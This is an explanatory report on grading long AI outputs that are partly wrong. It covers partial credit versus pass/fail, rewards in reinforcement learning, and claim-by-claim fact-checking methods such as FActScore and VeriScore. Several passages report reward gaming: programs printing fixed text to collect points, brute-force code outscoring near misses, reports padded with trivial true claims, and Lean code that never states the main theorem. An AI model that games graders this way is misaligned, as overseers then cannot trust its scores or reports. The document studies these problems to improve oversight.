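# Grading long AI outputs that are partly right and partly wrong

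## What is being graded and why it is hard

Grading a long AI output means scoring a proof, a research report or the record of an agent's work when it is partly right and partly wrong. Schoolteachers and journal referees have long faced the same problem with human work. It is more pressing with AI because the outputs are long and numerous, they often concern matters that few people can check, and developers use the scores in training.

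On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting one obsolete citation. Alex Townsend, a Cornell University mathematician, told Retraction Watch that the cascade didn't surprise him and that he expected more errors to turn up.

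The papers took less work to produce than to check. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Around 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, but the three withdrawn papers had none, as the mathematics blog Xena noted in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Somebody has to read the papers without Lean code. A reader who finds an error such as a wrong sign still has to decide what the paper is worth, since the pages around the error may contain sound mathematics that another proof could use.

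### The overseer and the score

The overseer is the person, AI system or combination of the two responsible for judging an AI's output. The grader is whoever or whatever assigns the score. An overseer can grade alone or hand the work to contractors or another model.

Reviewing even a short output takes time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' experience in the relevant programming language spent a median of around fifty minutes reviewing each answer containing code. Specialist work also requires expert reviewers. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems posed by experts in their own fields, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, the company thought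 at least five of its attempts were likely to be correct. One that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, as dig.watch reported in *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let an overseer judge work that is too long or too difficult to judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a judge. Another method gives the grader a critic, an AI model that points out faults in an output. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a weaker but trusted judge, human or AI, trying to get useful work out of a stronger model that it has no grounds to trust. The paper focuses on a model that is right most of the time but not always, and on how knowing this affects the judge. People tend to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence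 against it. This is called automation bias. It plausibly also occurs within a single long output, where a reader who has found the first forty steps sound has little reason to slow down at the forty-first.

Scores affect later outputs because developers use them in training. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that in reinforcement learning, developers reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several outputs for the same prompt, and people rate them. Developers then train a second model to predict those ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards outputs that the second model scores highly. This builds the graders' habitual mistakes into the policy along with their correct judgements. For example, if graders often give false credit (points for something the output did not do or got wrong), training makes outputs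 with those faults more common. McAleese and colleagues warn that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in human evaluation could lead to dangerous policies.

This is less of a worry when a problem has one numerical answer, which anyone can compare with the answer key. Another OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the tasks people want help with are harder to judge: "maybe it's mostly correct but has some errors".

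### Why long outputs are usually partly wrong

Suppose that a proof has 100 steps and that each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the whole proof is right is then 0.98 multiplied by itself a hundred times:

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

If a model has an independent 2% chance of getting each step of a 100-step proof wrong, about 87% of its proofs will contain a wrong step, although the average proof will contain only two. Nearly three quarters of all these proofs will have one, two or three wrong steps, so at least 97% of their steps will be correct. At the same error rate, the chance that a whole proof is correct falls from 82% at ten steps to about two in a billion at a thousand. To write a flawless 100-step proof nine times out of ten, the model would need to reduce its error rate to roughly one step in 950.

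Real steps are not independent, though. A later step often uses the result of an earlier one, so a single mistake can make a whole run of steps false. A model that misunderstands a definition is likely to misapply it each time it comes up. Errors also cluster in hard passages. Dependence can also help, because an agent that arrives at an absurd total may go back and find the mistake that caused it.

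How much this changes the 13% depends on what the 0.98 measures. If it is the average share of steps that are right, the share of proofs that are flawless can vary widely. If the first mistake in a proof spoils every later step, a 98% average means that first mistakes occur about once in 2,500 steps, and about 96% of proofs are free of error. If every proof has exactly two wrong steps, the average is still 98%, but no proof is flawless. However, if 0.98 is the chance that a step is right given that every earlier step was right, the 13% holds exactly, even if the steps are not independent, because multiplying those conditional chances gives the probability that the whole proof is right.

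A grader who only counts wrong steps learns fairly little. For example, three of OpenAI's papers failed because of a single sign error.

### Units and kinds of error

Before counting anything, a grader has to divide the output into units, the parts that each get their own verdict. In a report, the natural unit is the claim, a statement that is true or false regardless of the text around it. In a proof or calculation, it is the step, and the grader checks whether it follows from what came before. An agent also opens files, runs searches and sends messages. For these, the unit is the action, and the grader judges whether it was sound given the information the agent had at the time. The full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results on one task is an agent run, which many papers call a trajectory.

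The choice of grading unit, such as a claim or a reasoning step, can reverse the verdict on a sentence. For example, "The total is $50,000" may be false as a claim about the world but still follow from the figures above it.

Graders need to separate two kinds of mistake. The first error is the earliest step that is wrong in itself. An inherited error is a step that follows validly from an earlier mistake and is wrong only for that reason. A new mistake can also occur after the first error and be independent of it. Many examiners give credit for inherited errors because the reasoning in them is sound, a rule called error carried forward. To apply this rule, somebody has to trace which steps depend on which, and in a long output this may be most of the work.

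Omissions pose a different problem because there is no unit to mark wrong. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that have Lean code attached in OpenAI's papers, the code never states the paper's main theorem, let alone proves it, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results. Every line of the code can be correct, in which case a grader who checks it line by line will find no errors. To notice what is missing, the grader needs a separate statement of what should be there.

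A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, each usually with a weight, and a criterion can require that something be present. Graders using the same rubric can still disagree. Researchers commonly measure their agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The correction matters when most parts of an output are right, because two graders who each marked 95% of the parts right at random would still agree on more than 90% of them. When graders give marks on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

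### Three approaches to the same output

An overseer can check claims one by one to learn how much of the output is true, and locate the errors to learn where it went wrong. To judge how much the errors matter, the overseer can weight them by severity, deducting more points for those that do more harm.

The share of an output's statements that are true and its usefulness can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders. McAleese and colleagues imagine two critiques of a faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim; the other raises two minor quibbles, both true. The second has the higher share of true statements, but anyone who has to run the program would rather have the first. The researchers therefore asked contractors for several ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7: whether the critique left out any clear and severe problem, whether it caught a particular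 bug known in advance, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. Separate ratings preserve the information, but each contractor must still decide how to weigh these qualities against each other in the overall rating.

### A ten-step example

An invented agent run, small enough to check by hand, shows the difficulty. A company needs 1,000 units of a part within thirty days and asks an agent to recommend the cheaper of two suppliers. Supplier A quotes €48 a unit plus €2,000 for delivery. Supplier B quotes $54,000, including delivery. At an exchange rate of $1.16 to the euro, A's total is $58,000, so the agent should recommend B.

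| Step | What the agent does | Verdict on the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and notes the quantity and the deadline | Right |
| 2 | Finds both suppliers' quotations | Right |
| 3 | Records B's total as $54,000 | Right |
| 4 | Reads A's euro prices as dollars | Wrong in itself: the first error |
| 5 | Multiplies $48 by 1,000 and gets $48,000 | Inherited error |
| 6 | Adds $2,000 for delivery and gets $50,000 | Inherited error |
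| 7 | Subtracts, and finds A cheaper by $4,000 | Inherited error |
| 8 | Checks delivery times separately and finds that both suppliers can meet the deadline | Right |
| 9 | Gives the wrong date for the company's existing supply contract | Wrong in itself, unrelated to step 4 |
| 10 | Recommends A | Inherited error |

The run includes everything the company asked for. The recommendation doesn't depend on the contract date, so correcting step 9 would change only one line of the record. Correcting step 4 would also change steps 5, 6, 7 and 10, even though the agent's arithmetic is correct and A is the sensible choice given the figures it had. If the company follows the advice, it will pay $4,000 too much.

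## Choosing between pass/fail and partial credit

People use scores to accept or reject a piece of work, rank several attempts, train a model, or tell someone what to repair. Pass/fail suits accepting and rejecting, and partial credit suits ranking. For training, the choice depends mostly on how often the model already succeeds completely. Someone repairing the work needs the verdict on each part more than a total score.

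The supplier run from the ten-step example shows how much a score can depend on the grading method. Under pass/fail grading, the run fails because it recommends the wrong supplier. Under partial credit, it scores 0.4 because four of its ten steps are right, or 0.8 if the grader carries errors forward and also credits steps 5, 6, 7 and 10.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose an output meets nine of a rubric's ten equally important criteria. If each criterion gets a verdict of 1 when met and 0 when not, the weighted sum of the verdicts is 0.9 and their product is 0. *RubricSearch* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) computes both scores while training an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web. Each of the K criteria has a verdict z and a weight w, and the weights add up to 1.

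Partial completion: s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

Complete correctness: v = z₁ × z₂ × … × z_K

The training reward uses the sum, so an agent that identifies a film but not its worldwide gross still gets partial credit. The product identifies the fully correct answers, and only these can earn an optional bonus for using fewer searches. If failed attempts could earn the bonus too, an agent could increase its reward by giving up early.

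Weights have no effect in a product, so a missing date lowers the score as much as a wrong conclusion. A product also magnifies grading mistakes. If a grader judges each criterion correctly with probability 0.95, independently, a flawless output passes all ten criteria only 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), while its weighted sum averages 0.95. A product therefore works best with a short list of criteria that all matter. A cap, which limits the total when a given fault is present, is a compromise between a product and a weighted sum.

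### Accepting or rejecting

An overseer has to accept or reject a report, and an average score can hide a reason to reject it. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, points out that a score of 60% might mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or only a lack of polish. Its rubrics mark some criteria as mandatory, so an overseer can require a report to meet all of those and use the optional ones to judge how good it is.

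Some work is nearly worthless if it has one fault. A security patch that closes nine of ten ways into a system still lets an attacker in through the tenth, and a proof with one false step doesn't establish its theorem. The argument for giving such work partial credit is that a near miss may take little work to fix, and the amount of work needed can serve as the score.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with manual review of software written by an AI agent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed tests written by the projects' own developers 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR also reviewed a sample of 15 submissions by hand to see whether the projects could adopt the code without substantial extra work, and none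 was usable as it stood.

METR estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for the four submissions that had passed the tests. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so even code that passed left about a third of the work to do. These estimates are rough and were made by people who hadn't written the original code, and both projects have high standards. Still, an estimate of repair time is far more useful to a manager than knowing only that the code was rejected.

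A pass means only that the work met the criteria the grader checked. The tests and the reviewers both gave pass/fail verdicts, but they disagreed because the tests checked only what the code did. All four submissions that passed the tests had inadequate tests of their own, and three had missing or incorrect documentation.

METR (2026) later asked four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. After allowing for noise in the reviewers' decisions, it concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. To measure the noise, it had mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although they rated them on average about 90% of the way to being acceptable. Much good work is evidently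 so close to the threshold that a reviewer's taste can decide whether it passes. It makes sense to record how close each rejected patch came to being accepted, even when the decision has to be yes or no.

### Ranking attempts

Pass/fail is a poor way to compare attempts at a hard task, because they may all fail. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored three agents on 70 consulting tasks. All three failed its acceptance rule on 45 of the tasks, so the rule could not separate them there. Its continuous score still produced a ranking. With ties split, Gemini came first on 37.6% of tasks, OpenAI's o3 on 35.5% and Claude on 26.9%. The paper reports 90.5% concordance between this score and expert judgement. It recommends the continuous score for research and the acceptance rule for deciding whether an agent is ready for real work. Fine-grained scores help in mathematics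 too. The AI grader ProofGrader uses them and picks better proofs than a pass/fail grader does.

Partial credit gives a finer ranking than pass/fail, but the order can still be wrong. Suppose a second agent correctly recommends supplier B but makes three harmless slips in ten steps. It scores 0.7, while the first run scores 0.8 if the grader carries errors forward. The best of several attempts may also be unusable, so an overseer who ranks attempts should still grade the top one pass/fail.

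### Training a model

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of what the score should cover in training. It compared two versions of a language model, one trained using only the final answers to school mathematics problems and the other trained to imitate worked solutions step by step. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose among them either by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. People then checked the reasoning in solutions whose final answers were right.

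| Training | How they chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked steps | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar answers but different rates of bad reasoning. One solution reached the correct total of 12 face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are noisy, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. Models have improved enormously since, so the rates are out of date, but rewarding only the answer still gives a model no direct reason to avoid bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues advise scoring outcomes where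 a reliable and complete check exists, and scoring steps elsewhere.

The case for partial credit in training is that some common algorithms learn only from differences between scores. In GRPO, for example, the policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of scores in the group. With pass/fail grading, if every output passes or every output fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

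If each output has a 1% chance of full success and each group has 16 outputs, about 85% of groups contain no success (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that 70% of training steps in its hardest mathematics run had no effect for this reason, and recommends partial credit. Dai and colleagues found that partial credit produced more usable groups. The share of groups whose scores differed rose from 36.5% to 57.7%, but accuracy rose by only 2.1 percentage points. They had also changed the questions, so even that gain may not all come from partial credit.

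Partial credit can make little difference, partly because a higher partial score may not mean the output is closer to being right. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write programs, rewarding them either for passing every test or for the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the final success rates on a single try were almost equal, at 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without. Given 16 tries, the model trained with partial credit was slightly less likely to solve a problem at least once (55.6% against 57.6%).

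They then had another model sort the failed programs into near misses, which needed small fixes, and programs with the wrong approach. In 116 (36.5%) of the 318 tasks with both kinds of failure, a program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best near miss. In one task, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and outscored a more promising program with a logical error. Training on those scores pushes the policy towards brute force. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) also found that partial credit made the reward smoother without raising the final solve rate.

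Even accurate partial credit can slow learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple case in which the push that training gives an output is

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a policy writes a half-right answer, worth 0.5, 30% of the time and a fully right one, worth 1, 1% of the time. Everything else it writes earns 0, so the average reward is 0.16. The push towards each answer is its probability times the amount its reward exceeds that average, which is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the half-right answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the right one. The push towards the half-right answer is about twelve times as strong, and the policy may keep writing that answer for a long time. If half-right answers earn no credit, the push is positive only for the right one.

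Shang and colleagues compared pass/fail and partial credit on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. When the two started out about equally hard, both kinds of reward tended to work well. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and pass/fail did not.

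*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared ways of rewarding models during training for following long sets of instructions. An all-or-nothing reward raised the share of responses that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, while a reward for the share of criteria met raised it only to 53.6%. The benchmark counts only complete success, which favours a reward defined the same way. Partial credit still scored higher, 64.4% to 56.4%, in one of the three categories: conversations in which earlier instructions still apply. The paper reports 55.7% for an even mix of the two rewards, though the mix's three category scores average 52.8%.

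There is a good argument for partial credit on problems the model almost never solves. For the first 100 training steps, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) rewarded a model for each test passed, then switched to pass/fail. The model learned faster and more steadily than with pass/fail from the start. Li and colleagues tried a similar switch and saw no significant advantage, probably because their problems were easier. In their main experiment, models trained with either reward solved about three quarters of the training problems. These results suggest using partial credit while full successes are very rare and dropping it once they appear regularly. Dropping it also limits gaming, such as the programs in *Agnostics* (2025) that printed a fixed text to collect the points for running without a crash.

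### Telling someone what to repair

When the goal is to fix an output, an overseer should keep the verdict on each criterion and the reason for it, and may not need a total score. In the supplier run, the note "step 4 reads euros as dollars" would help someone fix the output, while a score of 0, 0.4 or 0.8 would not.

In its 2025 study, METR marked each submission yes or no for five kinds of fault: core function, test coverage, documentation, formatting, and other code quality. All 15 submissions had at least three. Any one fault might be easy to fix, for instance by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation, but the developer has to know about all of them. The maintainers in the 2026 study also gave a main reason for each rejection, which showed progress that was not visible in the totals. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches they accepted barely rose,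 but many patches went from failing the automatic tests to failing only on code quality, which is usually easier to fix.

### Two levels or three

A grader can also give partial credit within a single criterion. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues allow three verdicts, "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. They compared the verdicts of three AI graders with those of nine human experts on 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a score for each verdict and averages the scores; 1 is perfect agreement. Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

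Some of that rise in agreement is automatic, because if a human chooses "partially" and the AI grader chooses "not", they disagree on the three-level scale but agree on the two-level one. Random guessing also does better with fewer options, scoring about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. But the third level added little to the comparison of systems, since the research agents ranked in the same order on both scales. Gemini's scored 67.7% on three levels and 61.5% on two, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%.

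If merging the levels turns "partially" into "not", a report that partly meets a criterion carrying a penalty, such as "contains a factual error about the treatment", loses no points. For these criteria, it would be safer to count "partially" as "yes".

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the closest agreement between people and AI graders on a scale from 0 to 5, which seems to favor a longer scale. But under the paper's measure, the intraclass correlation, a 4 against a 5 is a small disagreement, whereas under F1 any mismatch is a complete miss. A longer scale can therefore do well when near agreement is good enough. When each verdict has to be right, an overseer can often avoid "partially" by splitting the criterion. "Compares both suppliers' full costs in one currency" becomes two questions, whether the costs include delivery and whether the currencies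 match, and the supplier run gets a yes and a no.

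## Splitting the output into claims and checking each one

Checking a long output claim by claim makes it easier to grade, just as splitting a criterion into two questions makes the criterion easier to grade. The grader splits the text into short factual statements, looks for evidence on each one, and adds up the verdicts. Researchers first used the method on biographies and have since extended it to research reports with hundreds of claims.

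### The procedure on a small example

Suppose the agent in the ten-step example sends the company this report: "The company needs 1,000 units within thirty days. Supplier A's total is $50,000 and supplier B's is $54,000, so A is cheaper by $4,000. Both can meet the deadline. The existing contract ends on 30 June. We recommend A."

The grader first extracts the claims, three of which are in the second sentence. It then rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. "Both can meet the deadline" becomes one claim about supplier A and another about supplier B, with the thirty-day deadline stated in each. Next, the grader drops anything nobody can check, such as opinions and advice. Finally, it retrieves evidence for the remaining claims and labels each one. In this example, the evidence is the company's request, the quotations, the exchange rate and the contract.

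| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The company needs 1,000 units of the part | Supported |
| The company needs the part within thirty days | Supported |
| Supplier A's total is $50,000 | Unsupported |
| Supplier B's total is $54,000 | Supported |
| Supplier A is cheaper than supplier B by $4,000 | Unsupported |
| Supplier A can deliver within thirty days | Supported |
| Supplier B can deliver within thirty days | Supported |
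| The company's existing supply contract ends on 30 June | Unsupported |

The evidence supports five of the eight claims, so the report scores 0.63. The grader dropped the recommendation because it was advice, so the only thing the company asked for has no effect on the score.

The score also depends on how the grader splits the output into claims. Two of the four checkable sentences are correct, so one verdict per sentence gives a score of 0.5. If the grader also extracts "Supplier A is a supplier" and "Supplier B is a supplier", the score is 0.7.

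The order of the steps varies. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, train a splitter that first drops uncheckable material and then rewrites what is left. Before splitting a sentence, it identifies relations between the parts, such as cause, time or attribution, so that the claims can preserve them.

### Adding up the verdicts

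Let n be the number of claims and S the number that the evidence supports. The simplest score is the share of claims supported, or precision:

P = S / n

A response with one true claim gets a perfect score on this measure. F1 at K, usually written F1@K, also rewards coverage. It sets a number K of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage, and combines the two parts with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of them:

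R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

With K = 10, the supplier report has a precision of 0.63 and a coverage of 0.5, and its F1@K is 0.56.

The choice of K is a convention. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets it to the median number of claims per model response in the same subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is easier to reach. If a typical response makes 20 claims and 14 of them hold up, full coverage takes 20 supported claims under the first rule and 14 under the second.

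### From FActScore to VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. It graded individual claims because sentences are often partly right. In ChatGPT's biographies, about 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Annotators judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim, which is a narrower question than whether the claim is true. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

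Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the claims from the three systems. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that estimated a system's score with an error below 2%. This doesn't show that it judges individual claims as accurately, since false passes and false failures can cancel out in an average.

The score rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute a verdict, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the score, keeps all three.

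SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search to cover more subjects. It also added a step that rewrites vague claims so they can be understood on their own, a check that each claim is relevant, and a metric called F1@K. The extra steps were slow. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4 took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another.

Their own method, VeriScore, has the splitter read up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after it, so that the claims make sense on their own from the start. It extracts only claims about events or states that a reader could verify. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. They complained that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one description of a museum into four overlapping claims.

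To test the verdicts, Song and colleagues gave three annotators 50 claims along with search results. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.73. In a larger set of 320 claims, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left the rest undecided. VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported", so more than 90% of the unsupported claims in this set were undecided, and some of them may well be true.

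Work since then has tried to make checking faster and the evidence better. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor to VeriScore. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) presents a checker that runs one search per claim and goes through the top five results. This checker agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did. In one example, SAFE wrongly concluded from repetitive search snippets that the film *City of God* received 50 Academy Award nominations.

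### How good the splitting is

Modern language models are very good at splitting simple factual text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the text. Thirteen (3.2%) were accurate but hard to understand alone, for instance because they used "he" instead of a name. The model missed only three claims.

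Those responses were biographies and short descriptions of things like mountains and chemical elements. Results from longer documents are more mixed. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) audited 500 claims from AI-written investment memos. All of them kept the intended meaning, and 96% had the right boundaries. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes an automatic grader for the full record of a research agent's work. A first human audit of its parsing, splitting and labelling found discrepancies in 71% of the units reviewed. After two rounds of corrections, about 4% had discrepancies, all minor. It seems unwise to trust a new splitter on a new kind of document before someone has read a sample of its output.

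Even a rare splitting error can be serious, because the splitter may correct the text it is supposed to copy. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a response with the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes down the right date, the verifier marks the claim as supported and the response gets credit for a date it got wrong. Checking every claim against the original text before fact-checking it prevents this. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) requires each name, date and number in a sentence to appear in at least one claim taken from that sentence, since losing one can reverse a verdict.

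A faithful splitter still has to choose the size of the claims, which greatly affects the score. Bouchard and colleagues graded the same responses by claim and by sentence. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. Part of the gap comes from filtering, because they removed subjective claims but kept all sentences. Most of it is to be expected, because a single wrong claim can make a sentence incorrect. The responses had about five claims per sentence, so if errors were independent, only 19% of sentences would be fully correct (0.72^5 ≈ 0.19). The actual figure is much higher, probably because errors cluster in the same sentences.

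Bouchard and colleagues also had a second AI grader regrade a sample of the claims and sentences. The two graders agreed more closely on claims (kappa of 0.78 to 0.84) than on sentences (0.63 to 0.70). Graders can disagree about how to judge a sentence that is half right, which is a good argument for smaller units.

Units can also be too small. Magomere and colleagues compared splitters in six test settings, using one small language model to split and another to verify. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, and the verifier's macro F1 was 65.5%. VeriScore's instructions produced 8.3 claims and a macro F1 of 69.8%. They also trained their own splitter with GRPO, rewarding it partly for leading the verifier to the right verdict. It produced 8.1 claims and reached 71.8%. A method that averaged only 1.7 claims did about as badly as FActScore's, though it used different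 models. The best size appears to depend on the verifier, so comparisons of two AI systems by claim scores should use the same splitter and verifier for both.

### Checking claims in research reports

A claim in a research report may depend on several papers, and verifying the claim can take hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to label claims in AI-written reports on questions from specialities in which the students had published. The researchers hid some claims whose correct labels they already knew among the others.

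Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. An expert who labelled every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set contained planted errors. The experts were evidently too ready to believe what they read, although planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than the errors that models make on their own.

The same experts then reviewed an AI verifier's verdicts and reasons and could change their own labels. The first verifier was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, and the experts reached 80% after reviewing its work. After two more rounds with stronger verifiers, they reached 90.9%. They had looked at the same claims four times, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Still, judging a reasoned argument about a claim seems to be much easier than researching the claim from scratch.

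Huang and colleagues also compared AI verifiers on 621 claims, nearly all labeled through this process. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-4.1.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims it recognised | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
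| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

SAFE and VeriScore rejected most of the supported claims. They look for evidence in search snippets, which rarely contain the whole basis for a technical claim. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, made the opposite error, accepting sources that were merely on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built, reads the whole report for context, finds relevant documents and queries each one in detail. With GPT-5, its accuracy rose to 87.2%. For a report with 300 claims, the GPT-4.1 version would cost about $350, or $63 if it checked ten claims at a time.

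The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval somewhat. The experts set the final labels while reviewing its verdicts, so those verdicts helped determine the labels it was graded against. The older methods also had to combine several claim verdicts into one verdict per sentence. They failed the sentence if any claim failed, so mistakenly rejecting one claim was enough to fail a correct sentence. On two older datasets, DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% and 82.0% of the existing labels. Huang and colleagues raise these figures to 94.7% and 93.0% after reviewing the disagreements, but reviewing only disagreements cannot lower the score.

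Many graders only check whether the cited document supports the claim, which is an easier and narrower task. In *DEER* (2025), two evaluators who judged this for 100 claims agreed with a kappa of 0.80. In the study of investment memos, reviewers agreed with an automatic checker on 188 of 200 claims that it had marked as refuted by a fixed set of documents. These are good results, but a claim can match its citation even when the cited paper is out of date or other researchers dispute it, and a citation check can't judge claims without citations.

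### Padding

Suppose a report makes ten claims and the evidence supports eight, for a score of 0.8. If the writer adds ten trivial but true claims, the evidence supports 18 of 20 and the score rises to 0.9. The report still contains the two errors, and the reader has twice as many claims to read.

F1@K makes this worse. With K = 10, the padding raises the report's score from 0.80 to 0.95, because the trivial claims also raise coverage to its maximum. With K = 20, the score rises from 0.53 to 0.90. The formula counts claims, so it gives the same credit for "Supplier A is a supplier" as for the correct total.

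The usual remedy is to remove duplicate claims. Tran and colleagues compare the meanings of claims numerically, flag pairs with a similarity above 0.92, and delete the claim that covers less. Huang's DecMetrics groups claims that imply one another and gives a lower score to a split with many overlapping claims. Its underlying model was right on 99% of its own synthetic test cases but only 72% of cases in MultiNLI, an established test of whether one sentence implies another.

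Neither method can remove ten different trivial truths. SAFE's relevance check was a step towards that, but Song and colleagues found that it also threw out claims worth checking. VeriScore's stricter definition of a claim excludes "3.2 is a number", but a report can still be padded with the capital of each supplier's country. The remaining option is to give important claims more weight, which requires someone to decide which claims are important.

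### Omissions

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures only precision, so a system can score higher by writing less. For example, a report that never mentions delivery times contains no false claim about them. A system can also decline to answer, since the score leaves out declined requests. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests for biographies.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a filter that deletes claims with weak links to the retrieved documents. The filter uses past examples to set a threshold at which evidence should support every remaining claim in 95% of answers. It met this target in tests with two small models and three sets of questions, raising the share of answers with no unsupported claims from 56–76% to 96–97%. But it kept only 4–31% of the claims and left 49–90% of the answers empty,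 and empty answers counted as fully supported.

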